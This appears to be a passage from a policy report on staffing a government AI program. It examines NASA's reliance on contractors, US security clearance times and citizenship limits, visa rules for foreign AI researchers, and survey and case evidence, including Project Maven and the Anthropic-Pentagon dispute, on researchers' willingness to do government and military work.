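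NASA kept using support contracts but tightened its rules. It stopped converting civil servants' work to contracts, required approval for new contracts worth more than $100,000 and agreed to turn 810 contractor jobs at Goddard into civil-service posts.

After NASA announced layoffs at Marshall, a federal district court found 22 support contracts invalid and declared the layoffs void. An appeals court eventually reversed that decision, ruling that the law gave NASA wide freedom to contract for services. The litigation lasted until 1978, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the union's challenge.

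Robert Gilruth, who directed the Houston center, thought the use of contractors had gone too far, though he accepted that Apollo could not have relied on civil servants alone. When headquarters asked in late 1968 about phasing out engineering support contracts, he replied that his center was "very weak in systems engineering" and had probably depended too much on companies to operate mission control. He wanted more engineers on his own staff, but budget cuts were shrinking that staff, and he expected to need contractors for several more years.

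### Turnover and cuts

NASA lost staff steadily even while Apollo was growing. Between 11% and 14% of its permanent employees left each year from 1961 to 1967, based on Van Nimmen and colleagues' figures. That is at least twice the recent rate at Los Alamos. In 1966 NASA had to hire 5,477 permanent staff for a net gain of 728. These figures cover everyone from engineers to clerks, so turnover among scientists may have been different.

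The cuts began before the first Moon landing, because most of the design and manufacturing work was done by then. As the table shows, NASA's contractor workforce shrank by more than 165,000 between June 1965 and June 1968, while its own staff grew slightly. By 1971 NASA had about 122,000 contractor workers, 68% fewer than in 1965, and 28,000 staff of its own, 23% fewer than in 1967. Most of the job cuts fell on contractors, as NASA had intended.

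Civil-service layoffs were smaller but did lasting damage. Marshall lost about a fifth of its staff between July 1967 and June 1970. Under federal rules, senior employees whose jobs were cut could take the jobs of junior ones, so some managers ended up working alongside people they had supervised. Many younger scientists and engineers resigned, and turnover among Marshall's research staff tripled in a year. Von Braun thought the worst effect was the breakup of teams that had taken years to develop.

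In fiscal year 1969 NASA replaced about two of every five people who left, and Marshall replaced only one in fourteen. NASA hired 925 college students in fiscal year 1966 but fewer than 200 four years later. Webb had wanted an orderly reduction, but NASA had no agreed long-term plan that would justify keeping its staff.

A state AI program that contracted out most of its work would also be easier to shrink than one with a large laboratory. It would still need to keep its core of overseers, because without them it might be unable to judge the contractors' work.

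### Would NASA's rule work for AI?

NASA's example suggests that a few dozen overseers may be too few. In June 1964, its human spaceflight office, which ran Apollo, employed 5,450 scientists and engineers, and about 44,900 others worked on its programs from outside, or about eight for each one inside. At this ratio, a government that contracted with a single AI company with 500 to 1,000 research staff would need roughly 60 to 120 experts, more than the 25 to 50 estimated earlier. Overseeing AI may take fewer government experts per contractor researcher, because some of NASA's engineers ran launches and tests instead of overseeing contractors. But NASA's ratio is a reason to treat 25 to 50 as a minimum.

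Finding AI experts would be harder for the government than finding engineers was for NASA. By July 1960 NASA had taken more than 12,000 people from other parts of the government, including Wernher von Braun's rocket team, one of the best in the world. NASA could often judge a company's design because its own engineers had designed and tested similar equipment. Most frontier AI researchers work for companies, so there is no government team like von Braun's for a president to transfer.

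Bellcomm may therefore be a better model than Marshall. The government could ask an independent organization to hire experts and supply them to the officials who manage the contracts. But AT&T was able to provide that service partly because it did not build rockets. An AI company would have the right people but would be checking its competitors or itself. A nonprofit such as METR or a federally funded research center would be more independent but would need people with frontier experience and the money to hire them.

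The overseers would also need to do some technical work themselves. NASA kept enough development work in-house to judge its contractors and, if necessary, take over from them. An AI agency could train smaller models and build its own tests, which would keep its staff's skills current and might make the jobs more attractive. This would be much cheaper than building a frontier model, but it would not teach staff everything that can go wrong in a very large training run.

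NASA also had more power over its contractors than an AI agency would. Nobody else was buying Moon rockets, so NASA could set the specifications and demand access to the work. AI companies have many other customers and can refuse a contract if the government asks for too much. Even very capable overseers would need contract terms or laws that give them access to the models, the test results and the people who produced them.

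## Security clearances, citizenship and visas

Overseers and laboratory scientists who need classified information must first get a security clearance, which US rules reserve almost entirely for citizens. About two-thirds of the leading AI researchers working in the United States seem to have earned their first degree abroad, and many of them are not citizens. A classified government AI program would therefore have far fewer candidates than a company does, and would wait months for most of its hires to be cleared.

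### From job offer to access

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. According to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, a federal agency or contractor first makes a job offer that depends on passing the checks, and sponsors the person for a clearance. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire and usually gives fingerprints. Security staff run quick database checks, after which some agencies grant an interim clearance.

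An investigator checks records and may interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95% of these investigations. An official then compares the file with government-wide guidelines and decides whether the person is eligible, a step called adjudication. Anyone who passes goes into continuous vetting, an automated system that keeps checking criminal, financial and travel records.

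A Secret clearance covers information whose release could seriously damage national security, and a Top Secret clearance covers information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage. Clearance holders may see only what their work requires. Intelligence material is often kept in separate compartments, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and a person with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval for each one. Some agencies also require a polygraph test or a psychological examination.

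If the researchers work for a company, the company needs a clearance too. DCSA examines its owners, including any private equity sponsors, and looks for foreign control or influence, according to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. The review could be slow for AI companies that have raised money abroad.

### Current processing times

The government publishes several measures of clearance times, and they differ widely. The table combines government-wide figures from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) with figures for defense contractors' staff from the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. The council groups Secret clearances with other moderate-risk cases and Top Secret clearances with other high-risk cases.

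| Measure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90% of cases (January to March 2026) | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process, contractors' staff, all cases (mid-2026) | 197 days | 243 days |
| Investigation alone, all DCSA cases (April to June 2026) | 57 days | 82 days |
| Official target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |

The contractor figures are probably the better guide for AI researchers, because the government-wide figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. An applicant with relatives and past employers in several countries is more likely than most to be in that tenth. Adjudication, which follows the investigation, takes up more than half of the 243 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance.

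Clearance takes longer still at intelligence agencies. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, it takes 9 to 12 months on average, and an existing clearance may not speed it up.

All these numbers are somewhat unreliable. In a December 2025 audit, GAO found inaccurate and incomplete statistics on clearance times, some caused by a calculation error at DCSA. Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council had changed its figure for Secret clearances in late 2025 from 104 days to 92 without mentioning it.

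GAO told Congress that average times for a first Top Secret clearance had lengthened from 2022 to 2025. The average for the fastest 90% of cases has since fallen, from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 early in 2026. This improvement may not last, because DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the summer, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

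DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a person. The average Top Secret investigation still took 82 days that quarter.

### Starting before the decision

Many people start work before the checks are complete. The council estimates that about 80% of the workers it tracks do not have to wait for a final decision, and that a preliminary decision for a high-risk post took 24 days on average in spring 2026. But only some agencies report these figures, and the figures include many jobs with no classified work. A preliminary decision would let a researcher join a laboratory and write ordinary code, but not see Top Secret files.

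An interim clearance normally lasts up to a year, according to *Interim Security Clearance*, a guide from a site for cleared job seekers. An interim Secret clearance does not cover information about nuclear weapons design, secure communications or NATO. It might be enough for someone who tests how well a model finds software flaws, but not for someone who tests whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon.

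The Institute for Law & AI suggests that agencies use interim clearances more, accept one another's clearance decisions and check an applicant's suitability for the job at the same time as their eligibility for a clearance. The Pentagon already transfers existing clearances between its own offices in about two days. Hiring a researcher who still holds a clearance from an earlier job could therefore save a program several months.

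### Grounds for refusal

The adjudicators' guidelines cover 13 kinds of concern, from debt to criminal conduct. Three of them are especially likely to affect frontier AI researchers.

When an applicant has foreign family or contacts, adjudicators consider how close each relationship is, which country the person lives in, and whether a foreign government could use the relationship to put pressure on the applicant. They also consider how deep the applicant's ties to the United States are. A naturalized citizen can hold a clearance, even at the highest level. But someone whose parents live in Beijing will probably face a longer investigation and a higher risk of refusal than someone whose parents live in Toronto.

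Foreign property and business interests raise the same worry about foreign pressure, but they are easier to deal with because a researcher can sell an apartment in Shanghai or a stake in a Chinese start-up. Shares in an American AI company are mainly a problem under the ethics rules, not the clearance rules.

Federal law also forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including recreational marijuana, even in states that allow it. Adjudicators judge past use by how often it happened, how long ago, and whether it is likely to happen again. Lying about drug use on the questionnaire usually hurts an applicant's chances more than the drug use itself. The Institute for Law & AI thinks these drug standards could disqualify or discourage useful people, particularly in Silicon Valley, and suggests that agencies look back over fewer years or grant more waivers.

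There seem to be no public figures on how often agencies refuse AI researchers. Such figures would understate the effect on recruitment, because people who expect trouble may never accept the job.

### Why most non-citizens cannot get a clearance

Executive Order 12968 of 1995 limits eligibility for classified information to US citizens, with narrow exceptions. A permanent resident who has lived in the US for 20 years cannot get an ordinary clearance.

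The main exception to the citizenship requirement for security clearances is the limited access authorization, which an agency can grant when it has a compelling need for a non-citizen's special expertise. It covers a specific program or project, goes no higher than Secret, and excludes intelligence and nuclear weapons information. The holder may see only what the United States could release to the holder's own government, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the holder's life.

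The limited access to classified information that Executive Order 12968 allows noncitizens could be quite useful for a British or Canadian researcher, because the United States shares a lot of Secret information with both countries. It would be nearly useless for a Chinese citizen. During the Manhattan Project the Army could clear Enrico Fermi before he became a citizen, but an agency that wanted to clear a noncitizen for Top Secret work today would need the president to change the order or make an exception.

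Citizenship also matters for unclassified government jobs. Competitive civil-service posts are generally open only to citizens and nationals, and annual spending laws restrict hiring anyone else. Companies and federally funded research centers have much more freedom to hire foreigners, which is another argument for using contractors.

### How many researchers are foreign

No AI company seems to publish the citizenship of its research staff, so the best evidence is indirect. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, traced more than 10,000 researchers whose papers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. It defines researchers' origin as the country where they earned their first degree.

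About 34% of these authors worked in the United States. Only 13% of the total had taken their first degree there, and 89% of that group had stayed. Researchers with American first degrees therefore made up about 34% of those working in the United States (0.13 × 0.89 ÷ 0.34), and the other two-thirds had taken theirs elsewhere.

China is the largest foreign source of researchers at American AI institutions. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, reporting on an analysis in The Economist, puts its share at about 35%. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) gives 2019 shares of 27% for China and 31% for Americans. The American share has probably not changed much, though the samples differ.

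The mix varies between companies. According to The Economist, half the staff of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory were Chinese, while about 15% of the OpenAI team behind GPT-5 had degrees from China. Many conference authors are students or professors, so they are an imperfect stand-in for the people who train frontier models.

A researcher's origin also doesn't determine their citizenship. Someone who graduated in Beijing in 2005 may have become an American years ago, while someone who arrived at MIT at 18 may still be on a visa. CSET found in *Voices of Innovation* that 87% of the leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad still had a US affiliation in September 2022. Many will have qualified for citizenship since then.

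The US government has slowed the last step, citizenship. Approvals fell by 72% in the first eight months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and the average wait reached nearly 13 months (Hindustan Times, *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time*, 2026). Denials also fell, so the agency was apparently deciding fewer cases rather than rejecting more. Government programs cannot sponsor researchers caught in these delays until their citizenship is approved.

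### Visas and green cards

Foreign researchers could still do unclassified work for a company or a research center if they can get into the country. The usual route is the H-1B visa for skilled workers, which normally lasts up to six years. Companies compete for about 85,000 new H-1B visas a year. Universities and nonprofit and government research organizations are exempt from this cap, so a laboratory run by a nonprofit could often avoid the competition.

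In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on some new H-1B petitions, and on September 18, 2026 he extended it for a year. The fee applies to new petitions for people who are abroad without a valid H-1B visa, or who must leave and re-enter to use one, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026). People who change from a student visa to H-1B status inside the United States are exempt.

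The government cannot currently collect the fee. After 20 states sued, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled against the fee in June 2026, and an appeals court declined to pause the ruling. A judge in California also blocked the fee and its extension at the end of September. By late October the immigration agency had begun approving petitions without the payment, though slowly, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (2026). The government has appealed both rulings, and Business Today's *H-1B $100,000 fee update* (2026) reports that the agency will collect the fee if the courts allow it.

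The $100,000 H-1B fee would hardly deter a frontier company, since it is about 7% of the $1.5 million a year that a typical researcher may cost. It would be a heavier burden on a national laboratory that pays a researcher $200,000. In August the administration also proposed a $103,265 fee for visas under the annual limit, which would apply to first-time applicants already in the country, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). However, the visa lottery now favors higher-paid applicants, which helps AI researchers.

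The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, suits senior researchers better. It has no annual limit, the $100,000 fee does not apply to it, and employers can pay for a decision within weeks. It initially lasts up to three years and is renewable. The employer must document achievements such as prizes, influential papers or unusually high pay. Many frontier researchers could do that, but an excellent engineer who has published nothing might struggle.

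Neither visa leads directly to a clearance. A researcher must first get a green card, which gives permanent residence, and then citizenship. People of extraordinary ability and those who show that their work is in the national interest can apply for a green card without an employer. Limits on each country's share of green cards can delay applicants from China and India for years. Most green card holders must then wait five years to become citizens, or three if they are married to a citizen. With the current 13-month wait, a researcher who got a green card today would usually become eligible for a clearance around the end of 2032, too late for a program that had to produce results in two years.

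### Special provisions for defense scientists

Several small exceptions already exist. A special type of H-1B lets up to 100 people at a time work for as long as ten years on cooperative research projects that the Pentagon administers. A 1949 law allows the CIA, with the agreement of immigration officials, to bring in up to 100 people a year, including family members, as permanent residents when national security requires it. Another provision lets up to five people a year become citizens after only a year's residence if they have made an extraordinary contribution to national security.

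Only the last of these leads quickly to an ordinary clearance, and five people a year would cover an eighth of the forty or so leaders of a state laboratory. Congress could raise the number, but it has been reluctant to make even smaller changes. In the early 2020s the House included a small green-card route for scientists essential to military research in its versions of the annual defense bill, but the final laws left it out.

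### From 1,000 researchers to classified work in six months

To estimate roughly how much the rules matter, suppose that 1,000 suitable researchers working in the United States have all accepted an offer. Each needs a Top Secret clearance, and the six months start on the day they accept.

| Stage | Assumption | Researchers left |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an offer | Starting point | 1,000 |
| Are US citizens | All 340 with an American first degree, and a quarter of the other 660 | 505 |
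| Complete the application | 90% | About 455 |
| Would eventually pass | 95% | About 430 |
| Finish within six months | 40% | About 170 |

The 340 comes from data but is approximate, because some people with American degrees are not citizens. The other assumptions are guesses. The 40% reflects the 243-day average for contractors, which a few very long cases probably inflate, so a fair number of people should finish sooner. The final number would be about 140 if a tenth of the foreign-educated researchers were citizens, and about 205 if 40% were.

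If 70% of the applicants got an interim Secret clearance, the number who could start some classified work within six months would rise to about 320. Requiring intelligence access would lower the number to about 65 if only 15% of those who would pass got through an intelligence agency's process in time.

At the central estimate, a fully classified laboratory that wanted 500 researchers within six months would need about 2,900 people to accept its offers, which is close to everyone with recent frontier experience. A team of 50 overseers would need about 290 acceptances within six months, but only about 120 with no deadline. Clearing the overseers would be much easier if it started now, before anyone has decided what they will oversee.

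In the first six months, faster processing would let more people start than changing the citizenship rule would. About 430 could start if all clearances finished in time, as they should if DCSA met its 75-day target. Only about 340 could start if the government could clear non-citizens but took as long as it does now. Over several years, changing the citizenship rule would help more, because processing delays end but the rule would continue to exclude non-citizens.

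### Keeping most of the work unclassified

A state program could classify everything, as the Manhattan Project did, but it could avoid many of these problems by classifying less. It could run an open laboratory with a small classified section for military uses and for tests that draw on intelligence, or it could leave the research unclassified in companies and clear only the government's overseers.

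The open laboratory looks best on staffing. Under the assumptions above, if it hired 500 people without regard to citizenship, about 85 could be cleared for Top Secret work within six months, more than enough for a section of 50. Its location would matter, though, because since 2025 a law has generally barred citizens of China, Russia and a few other countries from the nonpublic areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, including Livermore, unless the government grants a waiver.

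Unclassified work can still have strong security. A laboratory can keep model weights on isolated machines, require two people to approve each copy, and limit who sees the most valuable training methods. Export-control rules also restrict what an employer may show foreign staff, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as exporting it to their country.

The security case against this approach is nonetheless serious. Technical controls protect weights much better than ideas, since a researcher can leave the building with a training method in her head. A foreign government could threaten her relatives, and a private employer's background check would not include the intelligence files that might reveal such a threat. Clearance holders must report foreign contacts and travel, and face prosecution if they disclose secrets. A state laboratory would also be a more attractive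 target than any company, and the theft of a method cannot be reversed.

Clearances reduce the risk of spying but do not remove it. Those who favor classification can point to past spying. At a meeting of NISPPAC (2026), the committee that advises on contractor security, a speaker traced the present rules partly to the "thorough infiltration" of government, industry and academia by Soviet spies. But the spies at Los Alamos had passed the government's checks.

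The case for classification depends mostly on whether the state program is ahead of the companies. If it uses the same methods as Anthropic and OpenAI, hundreds of non-citizens already know them, and classifying those methods would mainly keep them from the program's own recruits. If the program pulls well ahead, or uses its models for military purposes, it has secrets that the companies lack, and classification is much easier to justify.

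If a program started open, succeeded and then classified its main research, about half its staff, possibly including the people who understood the work best, could immediately lose access to it. The program could reduce the damage by sponsoring every eligible employee for a clearance on arrival and ensuring that at least one cleared person understood each critical part of the system.

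## What attracts researchers to government work and what puts them off

Researchers who can pass the security checks and afford the lower pay still have to want the job. Some want to serve the public, influence policy, or work on problems they could not work on elsewhere. Others dislike secrecy and bureaucracy, or do not want the military to use their work. Most of the evidence concerns the Pentagon, so it is only a rough guide to attitudes toward civilian agencies such as CAISI.

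### Three surveys from 2019 to 2021

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung et al., 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, and 17% of those contacted replied. Respondents rated how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in an earlier survey. The researchers gave scientific associations more than 2.

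For CSET's *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and got 160 responses. About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative.

RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers in 2021 and published the results in 2022. The respondents had graduated from top computer science departments or worked at large Silicon Valley companies or defense contractors. Most were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses of AI, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. tech sector relationship*.

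All three have weaknesses. Only 4% of the people CSET contacted and 1.1% of those RAND contacted replied, so the respondents' views may not be typical. Two Pentagon offices paid for the RAND study, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's official filing on it, *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. This funding may have affected who chose to answer.

More fundamentally, none of these questions was about taking a government job. CSET asked about projects that respondents' own companies might do for the Pentagon, and RAND asked how comfortable people were with particular uses. Someone willing to work on a Pentagon project at Google, with Google's pay and colleagues, might never consider working at the Pentagon. The 38% is therefore a better guide to whether a government could contract with companies than to whether it could staff its own laboratory.

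Nobody seems to have repeated these surveys with AI researchers in 2025 or 2026, and the recent polls are of the general public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) used a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. ITIF's *Most Americans say tech companies should be allowed to set AI limits* (2026) found that 67% of Americans thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even when the government disagrees. Researchers who want such limits therefore agree with most Americans, though they trust the military much less than the public does.

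### What attracts people

Aiken and colleagues asked respondents for the most convincing reason to work on a Pentagon project. About 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding opportunities. When respondents chose from a list, they picked interesting problems most often, and a majority also picked access to unique resources. Just under half picked civic duty, and a similar share picked the ability to influence the Pentagon.

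The appeal of these benefits varied with how people felt about Pentagon work. Half of those who felt positive chose advancing the department's mission as a benefit, while none of those who felt negative did. Civic duty was the only listed benefit that the two groups chose at statistically similar rates. Recruiters would probably reach more sceptics by talking about serving the country than by praising the Pentagon.

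The appeal of government resources has changed since 2020. One respondent mentioned the Pentagon's "unique datasets and computational resources", but AI companies now have far more computing power than the national laboratories can devote to AI. Government researchers can still work on problems that companies cannot study on their own, such as whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, and can use classified intelligence about how foreign governments use AI. These opportunities would appeal most to people who test and secure models. Someone who wants to train the largest possible model would do better at a company.

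The surveys provide little evidence on the pull of good colleagues, which mattered at Los Alamos. The best recent evidence comes from Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind and wanted to influence his employer. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers left, but might listen if a few stars were ready to go, because such people drive their teams. If he is right, the first two or three well-known researchers to join a state laboratory would make it much easier to hire others, who would want to work with them.

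### What puts people off

When CSET's survey respondents gave reasons against Pentagon work in their own words, the most common was concern about doing harm, which 59% mentioned. From a list of downsides, they most often chose discomfort with how the department might use the work. Many also chose paperwork, clearance requirements, under-resourced projects and limits on publishing.

Few respondents objected to both the Pentagon itself and its bureaucracy. Under-resourced projects and clearance rules bothered many respondents who were positive about Pentagon work, but only 6% of those who were negative. Faster hiring and better equipment would therefore help the government recruit people who are already willing, but would win over few others.

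Limits on publishing probably deter professors more than company staff. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, though only 22% said the same of the trained model. Frontier companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a researcher at one of them would give up less than a professor by joining a classified program. But she could no longer talk about her work with friends at other companies, and might never learn how the government used it.

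Location is a simpler problem. Of the people CSET contacted, 39% worked in San Francisco and only 9% in Washington. West Coast respondents were not significantly more hostile to Pentagon work than East Coast respondents, which suggests that the problem is having to move rather than regional attitudes.

Political risk is harder to fix. The best recent survey evidence comes from biomedical science, after the Trump administration began its conflict with universities and cut research funding. In March 2025, Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School and colleagues sent a short questionnaire to more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Almost a quarter of respondents who had expected to stay in the United States no longer thought it likely, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). A third of those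 who had planned academic careers had changed their minds. Respondents had to recall their views from six months earlier, so the size of the change is uncertain, and AI researchers have many more employers to choose from. Still, young scientists evidently notice when government funding becomes less reliable.

AI researchers have particular reasons to be cautious about government work. CAISI's director resigned in 2026 after three months. In June its parent, the Commerce Department, temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express (2026). An Anthropic researcher might reasonably hesitate to join a department that had just penalized her employer.

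### How answers depend on the purpose of the work

People's answers varied more with the purpose of the work than with almost anything else. CSET tested this in an experiment by asking each respondent whether they would be willing to work on one hypothetical contract that their company might bid for. The humanitarian contracts used machine learning to predict extreme weather, and the battlefield contracts used it in augmented reality headsets for soldiers.

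Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on three kinds of military AI, whereas RAND asked about comfort with a range of uses.

| Survey | Use of AI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues | Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 86% willing to work on it |
| Aiken and colleagues | The same, for global relief with allies | 81% willing |
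| Aiken and colleagues | Headsets for US soldiers in battle | 42% willing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Military logistics | 6% strongly opposed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% strongly opposed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed |
| RAND | Lethal force without human supervision | 71% uncomfortable |

The CSET groups had only 19 to 27 people each, so the 42% represents eight people. But the difference between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant, and the other two surveys show the same pattern. RAND's respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with protective uses, including AI that intercepts unmanned weapons by force. Opposition to military AI is therefore weaker when the purpose is defense, even if the system destroys something.

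A government program that tested models for dangerous abilities or defended power grids could probably recruit from a much wider group than one that built weapons. That advantage would shrink if one organization did both kinds of work, because people hired for the defensive work could not be sure that it would stay defensive.

Government promises about how AI will be used may attract fewer researchers than officials expect. About 40% of CSET's respondents said that stronger commitments on safety or privacy would make them more willing. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, shortly before the survey, but two-thirds of respondents had never heard of them. After getting a link to the principles, more than half said they made no difference.

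### Project Maven

Besides surveys of what people say they would do, there are two cases that show how Google's staff acted in practice. One concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google had an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

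Most AI researchers outside Google seem to have agreed with the protesters. In Zhang and colleagues' survey the next year, 59% supported Google's decision and only 9% opposed it. Senior defense officials criticized the company, and its withdrawal set back the Pentagon's work on military AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. But Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the Pentagon kept the program.

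Opposition to military work continued at Google after Maven. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the military be able to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the administration cancelled its contracts and declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the administration had previously used only for foreign companies. Within hours OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

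Many researchers sided with Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in its dispute with the government. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). More than 30, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it, though he was also facing a customer boycott.

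Google then agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. About 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal, a number that later grew to roughly 1,000. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signatories asked Google to reject all classified work because they saw no other way to guarantee that its AI would not cause serious harm.

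This time Google did not back down. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, writes that staff had less influence than in 2018 because layoffs had made them more worried about their jobs and competitors had accepted similar terms. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organize.

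DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognize two unions, which would represent about 1,000 people. They wanted the right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Fortune (2026) reported that there was no staff-wide vote, so it is unclear how many of the 1,000 supported the request. Google declined to recognize the unions but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

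Turner resigned in June after months of trying to stop the deal. He says that nobody acted on his 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight before Google signed. Two other DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that those leaving thought the deals went beyond what they had expected when they joined. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns. Dean left in August, but Turner notes that there is no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

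Far fewer people have publicly resigned than have signed letters. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Google's contract is a poor test of that answer, because it does not commit the company to building weapons and says its AI should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight. People who leave may also lose valuable unvested shares. Still, the surveys probably overstate how many researchers would give up a job over military work. That is reassuring for a government that wants to buy AI from companies, but less so for one that wants to hire researchers, since those who disapprove of the Pentagon can stay at a company and never apply.

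Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that the departing researchers' main complaint was that Google could not see or control how the military used its models on classified networks. A government employee with a clearance might be able to see some of that use. But clearance holders see only what their task requires, and a model builder would probably have no more say over military operations than Turner had. Moving to government for this access would appeal most to people who want to test or supervise military AI.

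Some supporters of the military are also concerned about these uses. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, expressed sympathy for Anthropic's position and said that no current language model should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, is closer to a government employer. It is a charity founded in 2015 and receives £100 million from the government. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to make defense its priority and threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not. Staff then sent a whistleblowing complaint to the charity regulator, warning that the institute was at risk of collapse, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*.

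The institute's chair, Doug Gurr, promised to "step up at a time of national need", but said some work on health and the environment would continue. The whistleblowers called management's response "performative". Several senior people had left in the previous months, and the institute expected to make more staff redundant.

It is hard to say how much of this was a reaction to defense work. The institute was already restructuring, critics had questioned its research, and staff accused its leaders of retaliating against them. The whistleblowers and Kyle agreed that it needed new leadership. But the order of events matters for a state AI program, because these people had joined an institute with a broad civilian mission before a minister tried to change it. DeepMind's objectors made a similar complaint about Google. An agency that announced its military purpose from the start would attract fewer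 applicants, but would probably also anger fewer employees later.

### Leaving companies for safety reasons

Some researchers leave companies because they think AI is developing too fast. In September 2026 Josh Engels said he had left DeepMind's safety team to join METR and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He had enjoyed his job, but thought there was a real possibility that AI would cause serious harm within five years. His former colleague Bilal Chughtai resigned at about the same time and called on companies to slow down, according to DNA India (2026). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and gave a similar warning.

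These cases show that a few researchers with excellent alternatives will choose work they consider more useful. Engels had the kind of experience CAISI needs, but he chose METR, a nonprofit. Much of what he plans to do there, such as judging whether companies' safety measures work, is close to what a government overseer would do, and at METR he could do it without worrying about federal hiring rules or a change of president. There is no public count of people who have made such moves, and those who announce their reasons are probably unusual. The researchers who joined Britain's AI Security Institute are better evidence that safety can draw people into government itself.

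### Would a national emergency change minds?

Supporters of a state program can argue that current attitudes are a poor guide, because researchers would put their objections aside if the country were in danger. They can cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent, and the RAND survey offers some support. According to ExecutiveGov, nearly 90% of respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression, and more than 75% saw Russia and China as serious threats.

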